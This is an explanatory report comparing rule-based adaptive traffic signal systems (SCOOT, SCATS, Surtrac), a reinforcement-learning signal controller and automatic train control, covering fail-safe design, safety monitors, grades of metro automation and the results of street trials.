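# Adaptive traffic signals and automatic train control: what decades of operation show about rule-based and learned control

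## How traffic signals and trains are controlled without human approval

Traffic signals and urban trains are among the oldest machines that direct the public without a person approving each action. At a junction, a controller in a roadside cabinet times the lights and often adjusts them to the vehicles it detects. On a metro, equipment beside the track works out how fast each train may go, and on many lines it drives the train too. Engineers designed such a system for Washington's Metrorail in the early 1970s to run trains with little direct involvement by their operators. Its main elements were still in use in many places when the US National Transportation Safety Board investigated a fatal collision on Metrorail (*Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains*, NTSB, 2010).

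Adaptive traffic signals and automatic train control both run as closed loops, in which the equipment measures the traffic, computes a response, applies it and measures again. People write the rules beforehand and can watch or step in, but nobody approves individual green lights or train speeds. Almost everything known about how these loops behave over decades comes from rule-based control, where engineers wrote the logic. Learned control, where a computer has fitted part of the logic to data or found it by trial and error, has a much shorter history. How far the rule-based record applies to learned control depends on what each part of the system does, so this section describes the parts first.

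### A car at a red light

When a car on a side street stops at a busier road, a detector (a wire loop in the road surface, a camera or a radar unit) sends the signal controller a "call", which registers that a vehicle is waiting. The controller gives green in phases, one for each group of movements that it times together. When the side street's phase comes round, a set of timers controls it. The first edition of the US Federal Highway Administration's *Traffic Signal Timing Manual*, since replaced by a second, explains how the timers interact.

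The green lasts for a minimum time, typically 4 to 10 seconds on a minor arterial road, regardless of what the detector registers. After that, each new vehicle can extend it. A passage timer starts when a vehicle leaves the detector and resets when another arrives. If the timer runs out while someone is waiting on a conflicting approach, the green ends, or "gaps out". If vehicles keep coming, the green ends when it reaches a set maximum time, or "maxes out". A yellow follows, then often a brief red in all directions, and the controller moves on to another phase.

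The engineer picks the passage time from the longest gap worth waiting for. For a detector that stays on while a vehicle is above it, the formula is

PT = MAH − (Lv + Ld) / (1.47 × v)

where PT is the passage time in seconds, MAH the maximum allowable headway (the longest tolerated time between vehicles), Lv and Ld the lengths of the vehicle and the detection zone in feet, and v the average speed in miles per hour. The factor 1.47 converts that speed to feet per second. With the recommended headway of 3 seconds, a 20-foot car, a 6-foot detector and traffic at 30 mph, the passage time is 3 − 26/44.1, or about 2.4 seconds. If it is much shorter, the green ends before the queue has cleared. If it is much longer, stray cars hold up everyone on the other road.

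Maximum green also guards against broken detectors. A detector stuck in the "on" position produces the same input as an endless stream of cars, and without a cap the cross traffic could wait indefinitely. If a detector instead stops registering cars, the waiting driver never gets a green. The usual remedy is to put that phase on "recall", so that the controller gives it a green every cycle whether or not anything has arrived.

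All of this is actuated control. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues, 2026) places it between fixed-time and adaptive control. Fixed-time control runs through preset intervals, usually with different plans for different hours and days. It needs no detectors, so detector failures don't affect it, but it cannot respond to unusual traffic. (Semi-actuated control is a cheaper mixture in which only the minor movements have detectors, and the main road stays green until a vehicle is detected on one of them.) Adaptive control keeps changing the timing settings themselves, often across many junctions at once. The *Traffic Control Systems Handbook* defines the three main settings as the cycle length, which is the time for one full round of greens; the split, which is the division of that time among the movements;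 and the offset, which is the lag between the start of the cycle at one junction and at the next. The offset lets a platoon of cars reach successive junctions on green. SCOOT and SCATS, the most widely deployed adaptive systems, adjust all three settings.

### A train on an occupied track

The railway control loop starts by locating the train. Washington's main line is divided into about 3,000 blocks, each 39 to 1,565 feet long and with its own track circuit. According to the NTSB, a transmitter at one end of the block feeds a coded audio-frequency signal into the rails. If the block is empty, the signal travels along the rails to a receiver at the other end, then to a module in a nearby equipment room that checks its strength and code. A good signal energises a relay, which is a switch worked by an electromagnet, and the raised relay indicates that the block is vacant. When a train enters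 the block, its wheels and axles connect the two rails and divert the signal before it reaches the receiver, so the relay drops, indicating that the block is occupied.

The trackside equipment then computes a speed limit for the train behind, based on the occupancy of the track ahead and the state of any junctions, and sends it through the rails as a speed command. If the train has to stop, the command is 0 mph. Staff in the operations centre cannot change these commands. The computation uses only the present state of the track circuits, so it does not account for a train that the circuits have stopped detecting. As the following train moves forward, it also drops relays, which changes the limits behind it.

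Automatic train control has three parts. Automatic train protection (ATP) limits the train's speed. Automatic train operation (ATO) accelerates the train, holds its speed and stops it at the platform. A supervision system handles routes and the timetable, and can change a train's running speed or the length of a station stop to keep the service regular. Under ATO the train runs at the lowest of three speeds: the ATP limit, the speed set for the timetable and the speed allowed by the stopping curve for the next station.

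IEC's *Railway applications* (2025), an international standard for metro control, covers urban systems in which trains report their own positions and trackside detection, such as track circuits, is optional.

### One layer chooses, another blocks

The timetable and driving functions choose a train's speed and form the performance layer, while the protection function (ATP) limits that speed and belongs to the safety layer. Under the lowest-of-three rule, even a badly performing performance layer cannot push a train above the ATP limit while the ATP works. On the railway, the safety layer also includes the interlocking, the logic that rejects any combination of signals and points (the movable rails at a junction) that would put two trains on conflicting paths.

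Road signals have the same division inside one cabinet. The controller and any adaptive system above it choose the timings, and a separate device, the conflict monitor or malfunction monitoring unit, checks what reaches the lamps. The *Traffic Signal Program Handbook* (Balke, Sunkari and colleagues, 2023) lists the faults it detects: voltage on the signals for two conflicting movements, a signal circuit with no proper voltage on any of its terminals, and bad operating voltages inside the controller. Engineers can also set it to detect a clearance interval that is too short or missing, or the loss of the "OK" output that a working controller sends, according to the *Traffic Control Systems Handbook*. When the monitor detects one of these faults, it overrides the controller, and transfer relays switch the lamps to a flasher.

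Caltrans' *Flashing Operation of Traffic Control Signals* (2026), part of California's traffic control manual, requires an independent flasher that keeps working even if somebody removes the controller, the monitor or both. Ordinary green lights are off during flashing. A scheduled change into flashing must not go straight from green to red, but the monitor may force the change at any moment. California's guidance allows flashing yellow on the main road with flashing red on the others. The Texas transport department's *Flashing Operation* calls for flashing red on every approach during a malfunction.

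A fault in the performance layer mostly causes delays. A poor passage time leaves cars queueing, and a poor timetable adjustment leaves trains bunched. People notice and complain. A fault in the safety layer may have no effect for months, because traffic moves normally until two vehicles need the missing protection.

The division is not entirely clear-cut, particularly on the road. FHWA warns that a minimum green shorter than drivers expect can increase rear-end crashes. None of the monitor's checks would catch that timing choice, because they can confirm that two conflicting streams do not have green together but not that the timings are sensible.

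### Which way equipment fails

Flashing red signals and a stopped train are safe states, the conditions designers want the equipment to enter when something breaks. The NTSB describes this principle, fail-safe design, as a requirement that no component failure may put the system in an unsafe state. A track circuit follows it by showing a block as vacant only while the relay receives a signal. A dead transmitter, a cut cable or a loss of power stops the signal from arriving, just as a train does, so the relay drops and the block shows as occupied. The train behind then stops even though the block is empty. Similarly, a train that receives no speed command, for whatever reason, applies a limit of 0 mph.

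In railway engineering, a right-side failure is one that leaves the normal level of protection intact, according to the EU Agency for Railways' *Right side failure* (2023). Such failures can be very common. Washington's control centre received about 5,000 alarms a week for track circuits that indicated a train where the tracking software found none, most from about 100 circuits.

Electropedia's *wrong-side failure* (2017), an entry in the international electrotechnical vocabulary, defines the term as a signalling failure that leaves traffic under a less restrictive condition than is appropriate. The standard example is a clear signal over an occupied track. The track circuit's design handles a missing signal well, but not a false signal that resembles the right one. At Fort Totten in Washington in 2009, spurious pulses from a transmitter's power amplifier leaked through the equipment rack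 into the receiver electronics, which accepted them as the signal from the rails and raised the relay while a train was on the block.

When the system fails to detect a train, one of its own precautions increases the danger. The equipment sends speed commands only to blocks it registers as occupied, so the undetected train receives none and its speed limit drops to zero. It must then stop, even though the train behind gets no warning that it is there.

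A wrong-side failure may do no harm if another part of the signalling system still gives acceptable protection. ERA's *Protected wrong side failure* (2023) covers such cases. The road equivalent would be a controller that turns on two conflicting greens and a monitor that cuts them off. Ageing relays are not the only source of these failures. *Wrong side failures of signalling* (2023), from the UK's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, cites several recent British cases, including a collision at London Waterloo, and points to the railway's growing dependence on software.

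When a system goes into a safe state, people also have to take over some of its work. Drivers at flashing reds have to take turns. Washington's train operators had a mode for faulty equipment in which they drove with the ATP cut out and no overspeed protection. Operating this way while the normal system is unavailable is called degraded mode.

### Grades of automation

Trains differ in how much of the driver's work is automated. The IEC standard ranks metros from grade of automation 1 (GoA1) to GoA4, and *Automated metros*, by the international public transport association UITP, adds a grade 0 for running on sight. The table follows UITP for grade 0 and Europe's Rail, the EU's rail research body, for the other grades.

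| Grade | What the equipment does | What staff do |
|---|---|---|
| GoA0 | No automatic control of the train | A driver runs on sight, like a tram in street traffic |
| GoA1 | ATP protects the train | A driver drives it |
| GoA2 | Drives and stops the train | A driver in the cab starts the automatic run, watches the track and can take over |
| GoA3 | Also handles departure | An attendant on board may work the doors and takes over in an emergency |
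| GoA4 | Everything, including emergencies | Nobody on board is competent to operate the train |

Washington's automatic mode in 2009 corresponds to GoA2, because an operator in the cab watched the console and the track. Unattended metros had already been running elsewhere for decades. At the end of 2020, UITP counted 80 unattended (GoA4) lines in 48 cities.

Main lines are well behind in automation. According to Europe's Rail, the common European rules for GoA2 on main lines date from 2023. Its work on GoA3 and GoA4 has produced laboratory prototypes and a demonstration with one pilot train on a Czech line. Going beyond GoA2 on main lines requires two components that the GoA2 design lacks, one to replace the driver's perception of the track and one to replace the driver's reactions to an incident.

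The grades record who does each job but not the method used. A train with nobody aboard can run entirely on rules that engineers wrote, so a high grade is not evidence of machine learning.

### Adaptive does not mean learned

The word "adaptive" causes the same confusion about traffic signals. An actuated controller is rule-based because an engineer chose the passage time, and the green ends when that timer runs out. SCOOT is adaptive, but it is also rule-based. Its timings change with the traffic throughout the day, but engineers wrote the model and the procedure that turn detector readings into timings, and that procedure stays the same even after a month of heavy traffic.

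Kwesiga and colleagues trained a signal controller on a simulated four-way junction by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error in pursuit of a numerical reward. The reward is the negative of all the vehicles' total delay, so less delay scores higher. The controller takes in the number of vehicles in each lane and how long each current green has lasted, and it outputs a probability for each of eight pairs of phases that can run together. No engineer wrote the rule for when to switch from one street to the other, which exists only as numbers in a neural network that training adjusted until the delays fell.

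Even here, hand-written rules limit the learned part. Before each choice, the program works out which of the eight pairs the signal rules permit and lowers the scores of the others so far that the network cannot select them. Minimum greens and clearance intervals still apply, as does the requirement that movements on one street finish before those on the cross street begin, so learning is confined to the performance layer. Because the filter is part of the same program as the network, it is a weaker safeguard than a separate monitor wired to the lamps, which a street installation would still need.

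Kwesiga and colleagues also list no maximum green time among their filter's constraints. At an actuated signal, an engineer sets the longest time the main road can stay green while a single car waits on the side street. With the learned controller, that wait depends on what the network learned in training.

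## How SCOOT, SCATS and Surtrac choose signal timings

SCOOT, SCATS and Surtrac all adjust signal timings to measured traffic, following procedures that engineers wrote. British government researchers built SCOOT, the roads department of New South Wales built SCATS, and Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh built Surtrac. The systems differ in where they measure traffic, how far ahead they calculate and which computer sets the timings.

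SCATS is the largest of the three systems by its owner's count. SCATS's *Who We Are* lists more than 65,000 intersections in 218 cities and 33 countries. TRL Software, which sells SCOOT, counts more than 350 towns and cities but gives no total for junctions. London alone had about 3,600 junctions under SCOOT, according to ITS International's *TRL makes SCOOT software openly available* (2018). Miovision put Surtrac at 350 intersections when it bought the system's maker, Rapid Flow. EP&T Magazine's *Miovision acquires Rapid Flow* (2022) also reported the purchase.

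These figures come mostly from the owners, and the city counts are a poor guide to size. *A Review of SCATS Operation and Deployment in Dublin* (McCann, around 2014) listed more than 250 cities and 37,000 intersections for SCATS. Since then the number of intersections has risen by three quarters while the number of cities has apparently fallen, so the older and newer city counts probably define a city differently.

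### Offset, cycle length and saturation flow

A 20-second offset works for a 20-second drive between two junctions only while both have the same cycle length or one's cycle is exactly half as long as the other's. Otherwise the offset changes from one cycle to the next.

Saturation flow is the rate at which a queue crosses the stop line during green. In Pittsburgh, Xie, Smith and colleagues (2014), in *Coping with Real-World Challenges in Real-Time Urban Traffic Control*, took it as one vehicle every 2 seconds, or 1,800 per hour of continuous green. A real approach has green for only part of the hour, so its capacity is lower. The University of Idaho gives the formula as

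c = (g / C) × s

where c is the capacity in vehicles per hour, g the green time, C the cycle length and s the saturation flow. With 30 seconds of green in a 90-second cycle, the capacity is 600 vehicles an hour. If 480 arrive, the approach has a degree of saturation of 80%. Serious congestion becomes likely as that figure nears 100%.

A longer cycle raises capacity because each change of lights wastes a roughly fixed amount of time. If the changes waste 10 seconds per cycle, a 40-second cycle loses a quarter of its time, while a 120-second cycle loses a twelfth. But a longer cycle also has longer red lights, including for pedestrians.

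### SCOOT: a running estimate of every queue

The British government's Transport and Road Research Laboratory began work on SCOOT in 1973 with engineers from Ferranti, GEC and Plessey. Most cities with computer-controlled signals then used fixed-time plans. According to *The "SCOOT" Urban Traffic Control System* (1999), a government Traffic Advisory Leaflet, the first systems that responded to live traffic picked a plan from a library to match the measured flows, and the next generation calculated new plans from current counts. The frequent plan changes often disrupted traffic, and neither method did as well as changing fixed plans by time of day.

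SCOOT instead keeps one plan and continually adjusts it (Hunt, Robertson and colleagues, *SCOOT*, 1981). A wire loop at the upstream end of each street, ideally just beyond the previous junction, detects vehicles soon after they enter. A central computer sorts the readings by their position in the signal cycle and builds a cyclic flow profile, a histogram of traffic over one cycle. One street's profile might show a dense platoon in the first half of the cycle and very little traffic in the second. Another street with the same total traffic might have a flat profile because a busy side road fills the gaps, so no offset would help much there. The computer blends each new cycle's readings with the stored values so that one unusual burst of cars doesn't distort the profile.

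The computer uses the profile to estimate the queue at the stop line. It shifts the recorded traffic later by the cruise time, the average driving time from the detector to the stop line, and spreads the platoon out a little because drivers travel at different speeds. Cars due to arrive on red join the back of a modelled queue, which discharges at the saturation flow when the light turns green. Cars that arrive after the queue clears pass straight through. For example, a modelled queue of eight cars at the start of green clears in about 21 seconds if one car leaves every 2 seconds and another joins every 8 seconds.

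The real queue may differ from the modelled one because some cars park or turn off before the stop line, or because the queue discharges faster or slower than the rate the engineers entered. One check uses the number of stationary vehicles needed for a queue to reach back over the detector. If traffic usually covers the detector while the modelled queue is still shorter than that, the model is probably underestimating the queue.

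SCOOT adds up the average queues to get its performance index. An average queue of ten vehicles causes ten vehicle-hours of delay every hour, so the index measures total delay. Engineers can add weighted terms for the number of stops and for the time queues spend standing over the detectors. Three optimisers then test small changes to the plan. The table takes the aims from Hunt and colleagues and most of the timings from the leaflet. A stage is a part of the cycle in which a particular set of movements has a green light.

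| Optimiser | When it acts | Size of one change | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split | A few seconds before each change of stage | 1 to 4 seconds | Reduce saturation on the junction's most saturated approach |
| Offset | Once per cycle at each junction | 4 seconds | Reduce the performance index on the adjoining streets |
| Cycle time | Every 5 minutes, or every 2½ when cycle times are rising rapidly | 4, 8 or 16 seconds | Keep the busiest junction in the group at about 90% saturation |

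The split optimiser compares changing the lights early, on time or late. It applies the chosen adjustment only to the current cycle but adds a smaller one to the stored plan, so a lasting shift in traffic gradually alters the split. A network of 50 junctions with three stages each and a 90-second cycle needs about 6,000 such decisions an hour. In the early installations, about two thirds of these decisions kept the planned timing.

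Each offset decision is based only on the streets next to one junction. Hunt and colleagues found that every such small area stayed close to its own best offset. They thought the whole network was then probably close to its best too, but could not establish this.

The cycle time optimiser works between limits that engineers set, typically a minimum of 30 or 40 seconds and a maximum of 90 to 120. It does not respond directly to a street full of queueing cars, because the junction may lack capacity and need a longer cycle, or the red may be too long and the cycle should be shorter. SCOOT's other two optimisers handle congestion, and they favour short streets where a queue could soon block the junction behind.

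### Why SCOOT changes timings in small steps

Switching from one complete plan to another delays traffic for two or more cycles, even with the best transition methods the laboratory had compared. The new plan then has to run for at least 10 or 15 minutes to make up for this delay, so calculating it requires a forecast of traffic that far ahead, despite large random variations. SCOOT avoids both problems by making small corrections to the current plan. These add up to follow a trend in traffic, so SCOOT does not need to forecast average flows over the next several minutes.

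Changing the timings in small steps also limits the harm from bad data. A few poor decisions in a row change the timings by only a few seconds each, and SCOOT usually identifies a faulty detector before the errors become serious. If the computer misses a decision, the stored timings stay the same.

Because SCOOT changes timings in small steps, it responds slowly to sudden changes in traffic. Raising the cycle from 64 to 120 seconds in 8-second steps takes seven changes, which at 2½-minute intervals take at least 15 minutes. Version 3.1, released in 1996, let the optimisers make larger changes during incidents and when cycles were already long. TRL Software's *SCOOT® Version History* lists a further increase in the permitted change to the split in version 7.

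### SCATS: measuring the gaps at the stop line

SCATS, which dates from 1975, has its detectors near the stop line, whereas SCOOT's are upstream. In Dublin, which has used SCATS since 1989, a typical loop is 4.5 metres long and lies about 2 metres behind the stop line. A loop there cannot detect a platoon before it reaches the junction, so SCATS measures how fully traffic used the green that has just ended and adjusts the next cycle accordingly.

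Counting cars is not enough for this, because twelve cars may be a full load for one green and a light load for another. Peter Lowrie, who devised the SCATS algorithms, used the gaps between vehicles as well, according to Brown, in *Traffic Signal Management needs understanding and skills*. McCann gives the formula for the degree of saturation as

DS = [g − (T − t × n)] / g

where g is the green time in seconds, T the total time during the green when no vehicle is over the detector, n the number of vehicles and t the average gap when the lane is carrying its maximum flow. The product t × n is the amount of empty time that n vehicles need even when they follow each other as closely as they normally do. Any empty time beyond that is wasted green.

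Suppose 12 vehicles cross during a 30-second green and t is 1 second. If the detector was empty for a total of 18 seconds, the vehicles needed 12 of those seconds and the other 6 were wasted, so DS = (30 − 6)/30, or 80%. If the detector was empty for only 12 seconds, perhaps because several of the 12 vehicles were slow lorries, none were wasted and DS is 100%. With the same number of vehicles and 9 empty seconds, DS is 110%, which SCATS treats as over-saturated.

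SCATS sets t automatically by recording the highest flow at each detector and the average gap at that flow, and it updates both when a new maximum occurs. It also raises an alarm if a day's highest flow falls too far below the record. SCATS calibrates its measure from data, but the rules that turn the measure into timings stay fixed, as in SCOOT. Akçelik (1997), in *Fundamental Traffic Variables in Adaptive Control and the SCATS DS Parameter*, tested the measure against models of how queues discharge, calibrated with surveys in Melbourne, and judged it sound. The paper did not cover how SCATS uses the measure.

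SCATS controls signals at two levels. At the strategic level, regional computers set the cycle, splits and offsets for small groups of junctions called subsystems. Each computer can handle up to 250 junctions. At the tactical level, the controller at each junction can end a green early when traffic is light, or skip a phase that no vehicle or pedestrian has requested.

SCATS tries to set the split so that competing approaches are equally saturated. In McCann's example, phase A has 56% of the cycle and a saturation of 82%, while phase B has 44% and a saturation of 70%. The computer calculates what would happen if it moved up to three percentage points of the cycle in either direction. Giving A three more points brings the saturations to 78% and 75%, the closest match available, so SCATS uses that split for the next cycle. Engineers can also have it choose from a table of prepared splits. NPTEL's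 *Traffic Signal Design*, an Indian university course, describes SCATS as having no traffic model and selecting from a library of plans, which fits this second method better than the first.

SCATS also bases the cycle length on saturation. In one Dublin subsystem, the cycle length rises linearly from 100 seconds at 88% saturation to 120 seconds at 96%, so 90% saturation gives 105 seconds. Because SCATS takes recent cycles into account too, the cycle in McCann's example went from 114 seconds to 112, not straight to 105.

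### Joining and separating groups of junctions

All the junctions in a SCATS subsystem always share a cycle length. Neighbouring subsystems can also join and later separate, which SCATS engineers call marriage and divorce. Every cycle, the software checks the conditions that engineers have entered for each link. It may join two subsystems when the traffic between them exceeds a set volume, or when their cycle lengths come within 10 seconds of each other. Engineers can also make a link permanent. Joined subsystems adopt one cycle length so that a platoon of vehicles can keep getting green lights as it crosses from one subsystem to the next. When the conditions are no longer met, each subsystem returns to the cycle length that suits its own traffic.

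SCATS takes the offsets between joined groups from one of four plans, which engineers fill in by hand. For each plan, it multiplies the traffic flow in each direction by a preference score, also set by hand, and adds the results. In McCann's example, 1,250 vehicles an hour are heading into the city and 810 are heading out. The totals are 125,000 for the inbound plan, 115,360 for the balanced plan and 81,000 for the outbound plan, so SCATS picks the inbound plan.

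SCOOT's original design has no equivalent of marriage in SCATS. Engineers set the boundaries between groups of signals in advance, usually where the streets between them are long enough that coordination doesn't matter, and SCOOT varies each group's cycle time independently.

### Surtrac: a schedule for each junction

Surtrac has no common cycle or stored offsets. *SURTRAC* (Smith, Barlow and colleagues, 2013) describes the version that began running nine junctions in Pittsburgh's East Liberty neighbourhood in June 2012. A computer in each junction's cabinet uses cameras to track approaching traffic and groups the vehicles into clusters (queues or platoons). It records each cluster as a job with a number of vehicles, an arrival time and a departure time.

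The junction then resembles a factory machine that can work on only one job at a time and must finish each job it starts. Jobs on the same approach must stay in order, because cars cannot overtake each other into the junction. Switching to another approach takes time for the yellow and red lights. Within these rules, the computer searches for the order with the least total delay.

Suppose the main road has green, with a queue of four cars at the stop line and a platoon of ten cars due in 14 seconds. Three cars are waiting on the side street. Each car needs 2 seconds to cross, and each change of lights takes 5 seconds. The main-road queue must go before the platoon, which leaves three possible orders. The table gives the delay for each order in vehicle-seconds, counting the time each cluster has to wait before it can start.

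| Order | Queue | Side street | Platoon | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queue, platoon, side street | 0 | 3 × 39 = 117 | 0 | 117 |
| Queue, side street, platoon | 0 | 3 × 13 = 39 | 10 × 10 = 100 | 139 |
| Side street, queue, platoon | 4 × 16 = 64 | 3 × 5 = 15 | 10 × 10 = 100 | 179 |

Surtrac would hold the green for the platoon, and the three cars on the side street would wait 39 seconds. If seven cars were waiting there, Surtrac would let them go before the platoon, because the total delay would be 271 vehicle-seconds instead of 273.

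A real junction has more clusters, and the number of possible orders grows quickly. Surtrac compares partly built schedules that have served the same clusters and ended on the same phase, and keeps only the one with the least delay. For the example above, Smith and colleagues' formula gives at most 24 steps of calculation. Older methods searched every possible signal setting at every time step, which takes exponentially longer as the planning period grows. Surtrac's shortcut allowed it to plan for traffic up to 120 seconds away and recalculate as often as once a second. It carries out only the first part of each schedule before replacing the rest with a new one.

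Without information about the platoon, the computer would serve the queue and then switch to the side street, and the ten cars would arrive at a red light. To prevent this, each junction uses its schedule to predict when clusters will leave and in which direction, and sends these projected outflows to its immediate neighbours. The neighbours combine them with their own detector readings and send on updated projections, so information about a platoon can travel several junctions ahead of it.

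Surtrac plans each junction's signals as if the neighbouring junctions will keep to their schedules, but they may not. Small inconsistencies can make the schedules of adjacent junctions swing back and forth, which the designers call nervousness. Surtrac has an extra mechanism to damp these swings, and another that changes the lights early when a queue is at risk of blocking the junction behind it.

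Like SCOOT, Surtrac relies on estimates of queues that it cannot measure directly. After more than a year of operation in East Liberty, Xie and colleagues found that parked cars, side streets and camera errors could cause large errors in these estimates. Overestimates did little harm, because the system detected the empty stop line and ended the green after about 4 extra seconds. After an underestimate, the green could end with cars still waiting, and the system no longer counted those cars in later cycles. The team therefore added a correction that compares arrivals with departures on each street and scales up the arrival count if some cars seem to be missing.

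### What engineers still set by hand

| | SCOOT | SCATS | Surtrac |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it models | Queues and delay on each street | How fully traffic used the last green, and the likely effect of a new split | The arrival and departure of each cluster |
| Where it computes timings | Central computer | Regional computers, with some freedom for each junction | Each junction |
| Size of one change | A few seconds | A few percentage points of the split | Any extension of a second or more, up to the controller's maximum |
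| Main settings by hand | Cruise times, saturation flows, groups, cycle limits, weights | Cycle limits, offsets, conditions for joining, weights | Phase limits, detector positions and, in the pilot, the order of phases |

The settings in the last row reflect policy as well as measurements. In Dublin, only traffic on main-road approaches can trigger a longer cycle. SCOOT's operators can give extra weight to streets with many buses, or hold traffic at the edge of a sensitive area, which engineers call gating. By default, Surtrac gives every vehicle's delay equal weight, and the original version did little for pedestrians. Xie and colleagues later changed how it coordinated junctions to shorten the wait at one crossing.

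Engineers also overrule the systems. Dublin's engineers commonly fix the cycle length on main routes during peak hours, so the system stops adapting it when traffic is heaviest. Ken McCallum, a SCATS programmer, told Brown that local knowledge was better than anything the system could measure. Alan Finlay, a traffic engineer who worked with SCATS for many years, said that it needs little daily attention once set up well, but that the whole setup needs review after a new motorway or one-way scheme is introduced. The long record of these systems therefore reflects the work of the people who tune them as well as the software.

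Vendors now market Surtrac and SCOOT as AI, which makes it harder to tell rule-based control from learned control. Miovision's *Traffic Signal Control* calls Surtrac, now sold as Miovision Adaptive, a decentralized AI system, but the method it describes is still single-machine scheduling. TRL Software has added traffic forecasts to a version it sells as SCOOT 8 AI.

### Limits that the optimiser cannot change

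An adaptive system needs some timings that it cannot shorten, even to reduce delay. In Dublin, the SCATS computers set every timing except the safety ones, such as pedestrian clearances and the gap between conflicting greens, which the roadside controllers set. Surtrac works through an ordinary signal controller, which still enforces minimum and maximum greens and the transitions between phases. But installers raise the maximum greens and shorten the passage time so that the controller follows Surtrac's schedule more closely.

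SCOOT's optimisers take minimum greens into account in their calculations, but this has not always worked. TRL Software's list of fixes for a 2016 release includes two faults: the offset optimiser could break the minimum or maximum length of a stage, and moving a stage change could cut a stage below its minimum. The list does not describe any effect on the street. A roadside controller that enforces the same minimum would stop such an error from reaching the lights. The faults turned up about 35 years after the first design report, in code that engineers had written by hand.

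### When a detector or a connection fails

Missing data on a road can make a busy street look empty, whereas a failed track circuit stops trains. Smith and colleagues recognised this danger in Surtrac, where a junction that loses contact with its neighbour eventually has no data on approaching vehicles and may give their street far too little green. Recent data are good enough for interruptions of less than about 20 seconds. After that, the computer fills the gap with a forecast based on the flow at the stop line. If the sensors or the network stay down for a long time, it can use default phase lengths.

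SCOOT originally ignored detectors it identified as faulty. Since version 3.1, it has been able to replace the missing data with a historic flow profile for the same street. This keeps the timings reasonable on an ordinary day, but the profile doesn't account for new accidents or diversions. SCATS needs working detectors at the stop line to calculate saturation, and when they are faulty, Dublin normally switches the junction to a fixed-time plan.

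Losing the connection to a central or regional computer affects more junctions at once. Dublin's signals then switch to one of two local modes. In isolated mode, each junction runs on its own minimum and maximum greens, without coordination. In Flexilink mode, the controllers follow coordinated plans stored in their own memory. SCOOT also sends its instructions from a central computer, and the controllers reply to confirm them or report a fault. Since 1990, according to the 1995 edition of the Traffic Advisory Leaflet, they have also reported when each stage actually starts, so the model can allow for skipped stages and interruptions by emergency vehicles. Surtrac has no central computer, and when a junction loses contact, only its neighbours stop receiving advance warning from it.

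## What street trials of adaptive signals measured

SCOOT's developers tested it extensively in simulation but relied on street trials to judge its performance, because real traffic behaves in more ways than a simulator can easily reproduce. They sent out cars to time journeys under SCOOT and under fixed-time plans, and most later trials of adaptive signals have made a similar comparison. Journey times fell by a quarter in some trials and rose in others, and much of the difference depends on how good the previous timings were.

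### Floating cars in Glasgow and Coventry

A floating car is a survey car whose driver keeps to the average speed of the traffic. In the trials that Hunt and colleagues reported, four of these cars covered 16 fixed routes in each of four periods of the day, for about ten working days under each method of control. The researchers weighted the journey times by the traffic on each street and, where the data allowed, corrected for differences in traffic between days.

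In 1975 an early version of SCOOT raised average speeds in central Glasgow by about 8% in the evening peak but made no significant difference at other times. An improved version went on trial there in 1979. *The SCOOT On-Line Traffic Signal Optimisation Technique* (Hunt and Robertson, 1982) reports that a trial in two parts of Coventry followed in 1980. The trials in both cities compared SCOOT with up-to-date fixed-time plans. Engineers calculated these plans with TRANSYT, a program that searches for the timings with the least delay, and then adjusted them on the street. The table gives the change in journey time under SCOOT.

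| Area | Signals | Morning peak | Off-peak | Evening peak | Estimated saving in delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central Glasgow | 40 | +1% (not significant) | −7% | −6% | 12% |
| Foleshill Road, Coventry | 9 | −5% (not significant) | −4% | −8% | 27% |
| Spon End, Coventry | 13 | No significant change | No significant change | No significant change | 5%, after corrections |

Over the whole day, journey times fell by about 6% in Glasgow and 5½% on Foleshill Road, while delay fell by 12% and 27%. These figures imply that delay at signals made up about half of journey time in Glasgow, where stop lines were only 113 metres apart on average, and about a fifth on Foleshill Road. A similar cut in journey time therefore removed a larger share of the delay on Foleshill Road.

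In Spon End, SCOOT reduced delays on many streets but lost the gains at two badly configured junctions. At the first, it ran a right-turn stage in every cycle all day, although traffic needed it only in the morning peak. At the second, engineers had chosen one long cycle where the fixed plan used two short ones, so a pedestrian's request to cross held up the main traffic for longer. New settings cut the excess journey time at the first junction from 15% to 2% and turned an 11% loss in the evening peak at the second into a 3% gain. The 5% saving in the table is calculated as what SCOOT would have achieved with those settings, and is not statistically significant.

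### The difference between 12% and 20%

Hunt and colleagues put SCOOT's average reduction in delay across all 62 signals at about 12%. They also expected a reduction of more than 20% where the fixed plans were three to five years old. This second figure, often quoted with the first, combines the 12% with an estimate of how quickly fixed plans go out of date, and was not measured in a street trial of SCOOT.

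Most of the evidence for that estimate came from Leicester, where engineers replaced six-year-old plans at 39 signals with new fixed plans. Peak journey times fell by about 16%, which suggested that delay had been growing by 4% or 5% a year. An unpublished study elsewhere suggested 3% a year.

Suppose an area would have 100 hours of delay with new fixed plans and 88 with SCOOT. If delay grows by 4 hours for each year the fixed plans age, three-year-old plans would result in 112 hours. Replacing them with SCOOT would save 24 hours, or 21%, but the city could save 12 of those hours by recalculating its fixed plans.

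The larger figure is still realistic for many cities, because good new plans took one or two weeks of staff time per junction. *Adaptive Signal Control V* (Martin and Stevanovic, 2008) cites a US survey in which 38% of agencies did not routinely review their timings even once every three years. A city with outdated timings that installed adaptive control would benefit from both the updated timings and the continual adjustment. *Automatic Signal Retiming for Large Scale Networks with Vehicle Trajectory Data* reports that retiming seven junctions in Pontiac, Michigan, cut delay by 13.7% without adaptive control.

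FHWA's *Measures of Effectiveness and Validation Guidance for Adaptive Signal Control Technologies* identifies the quality of the timings that adaptive control replaced as the largest source of uncertainty about its benefits. Some trials that reported very large improvements, such as 90% fewer stops, had compared adaptive control with badly configured or very outdated timings. FHWA sees no reason to expect adaptive control to beat good conventional timings when traffic is stable.

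Two American trials of SCATS fit this pattern. In Gresham, Oregon, where the existing plans were three years old, Martin and Stevanovic report that SCATS cut weekday travel time by 16% and delay by 42%. In Cobb County, Georgia, *A Probe-Vehicle-Based Evaluation of Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* compared SCATS with newly optimised plans at 15 junctions and found that neither performed better. The roads also differed, so the age of the plans may not fully explain the different results.

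### Before and after in Pittsburgh and Florida

Surtrac's best-known result comes from its first nine junctions in Pittsburgh. In *Smart Urban Signal Networks*, Smith, Barlow and colleagues used GPS to record drives along the 12 busiest routes, first under the old control in March 2012 and then under Surtrac in June. Average travel time fell by 26%, waiting time by 41% and the number of stops by 31%.

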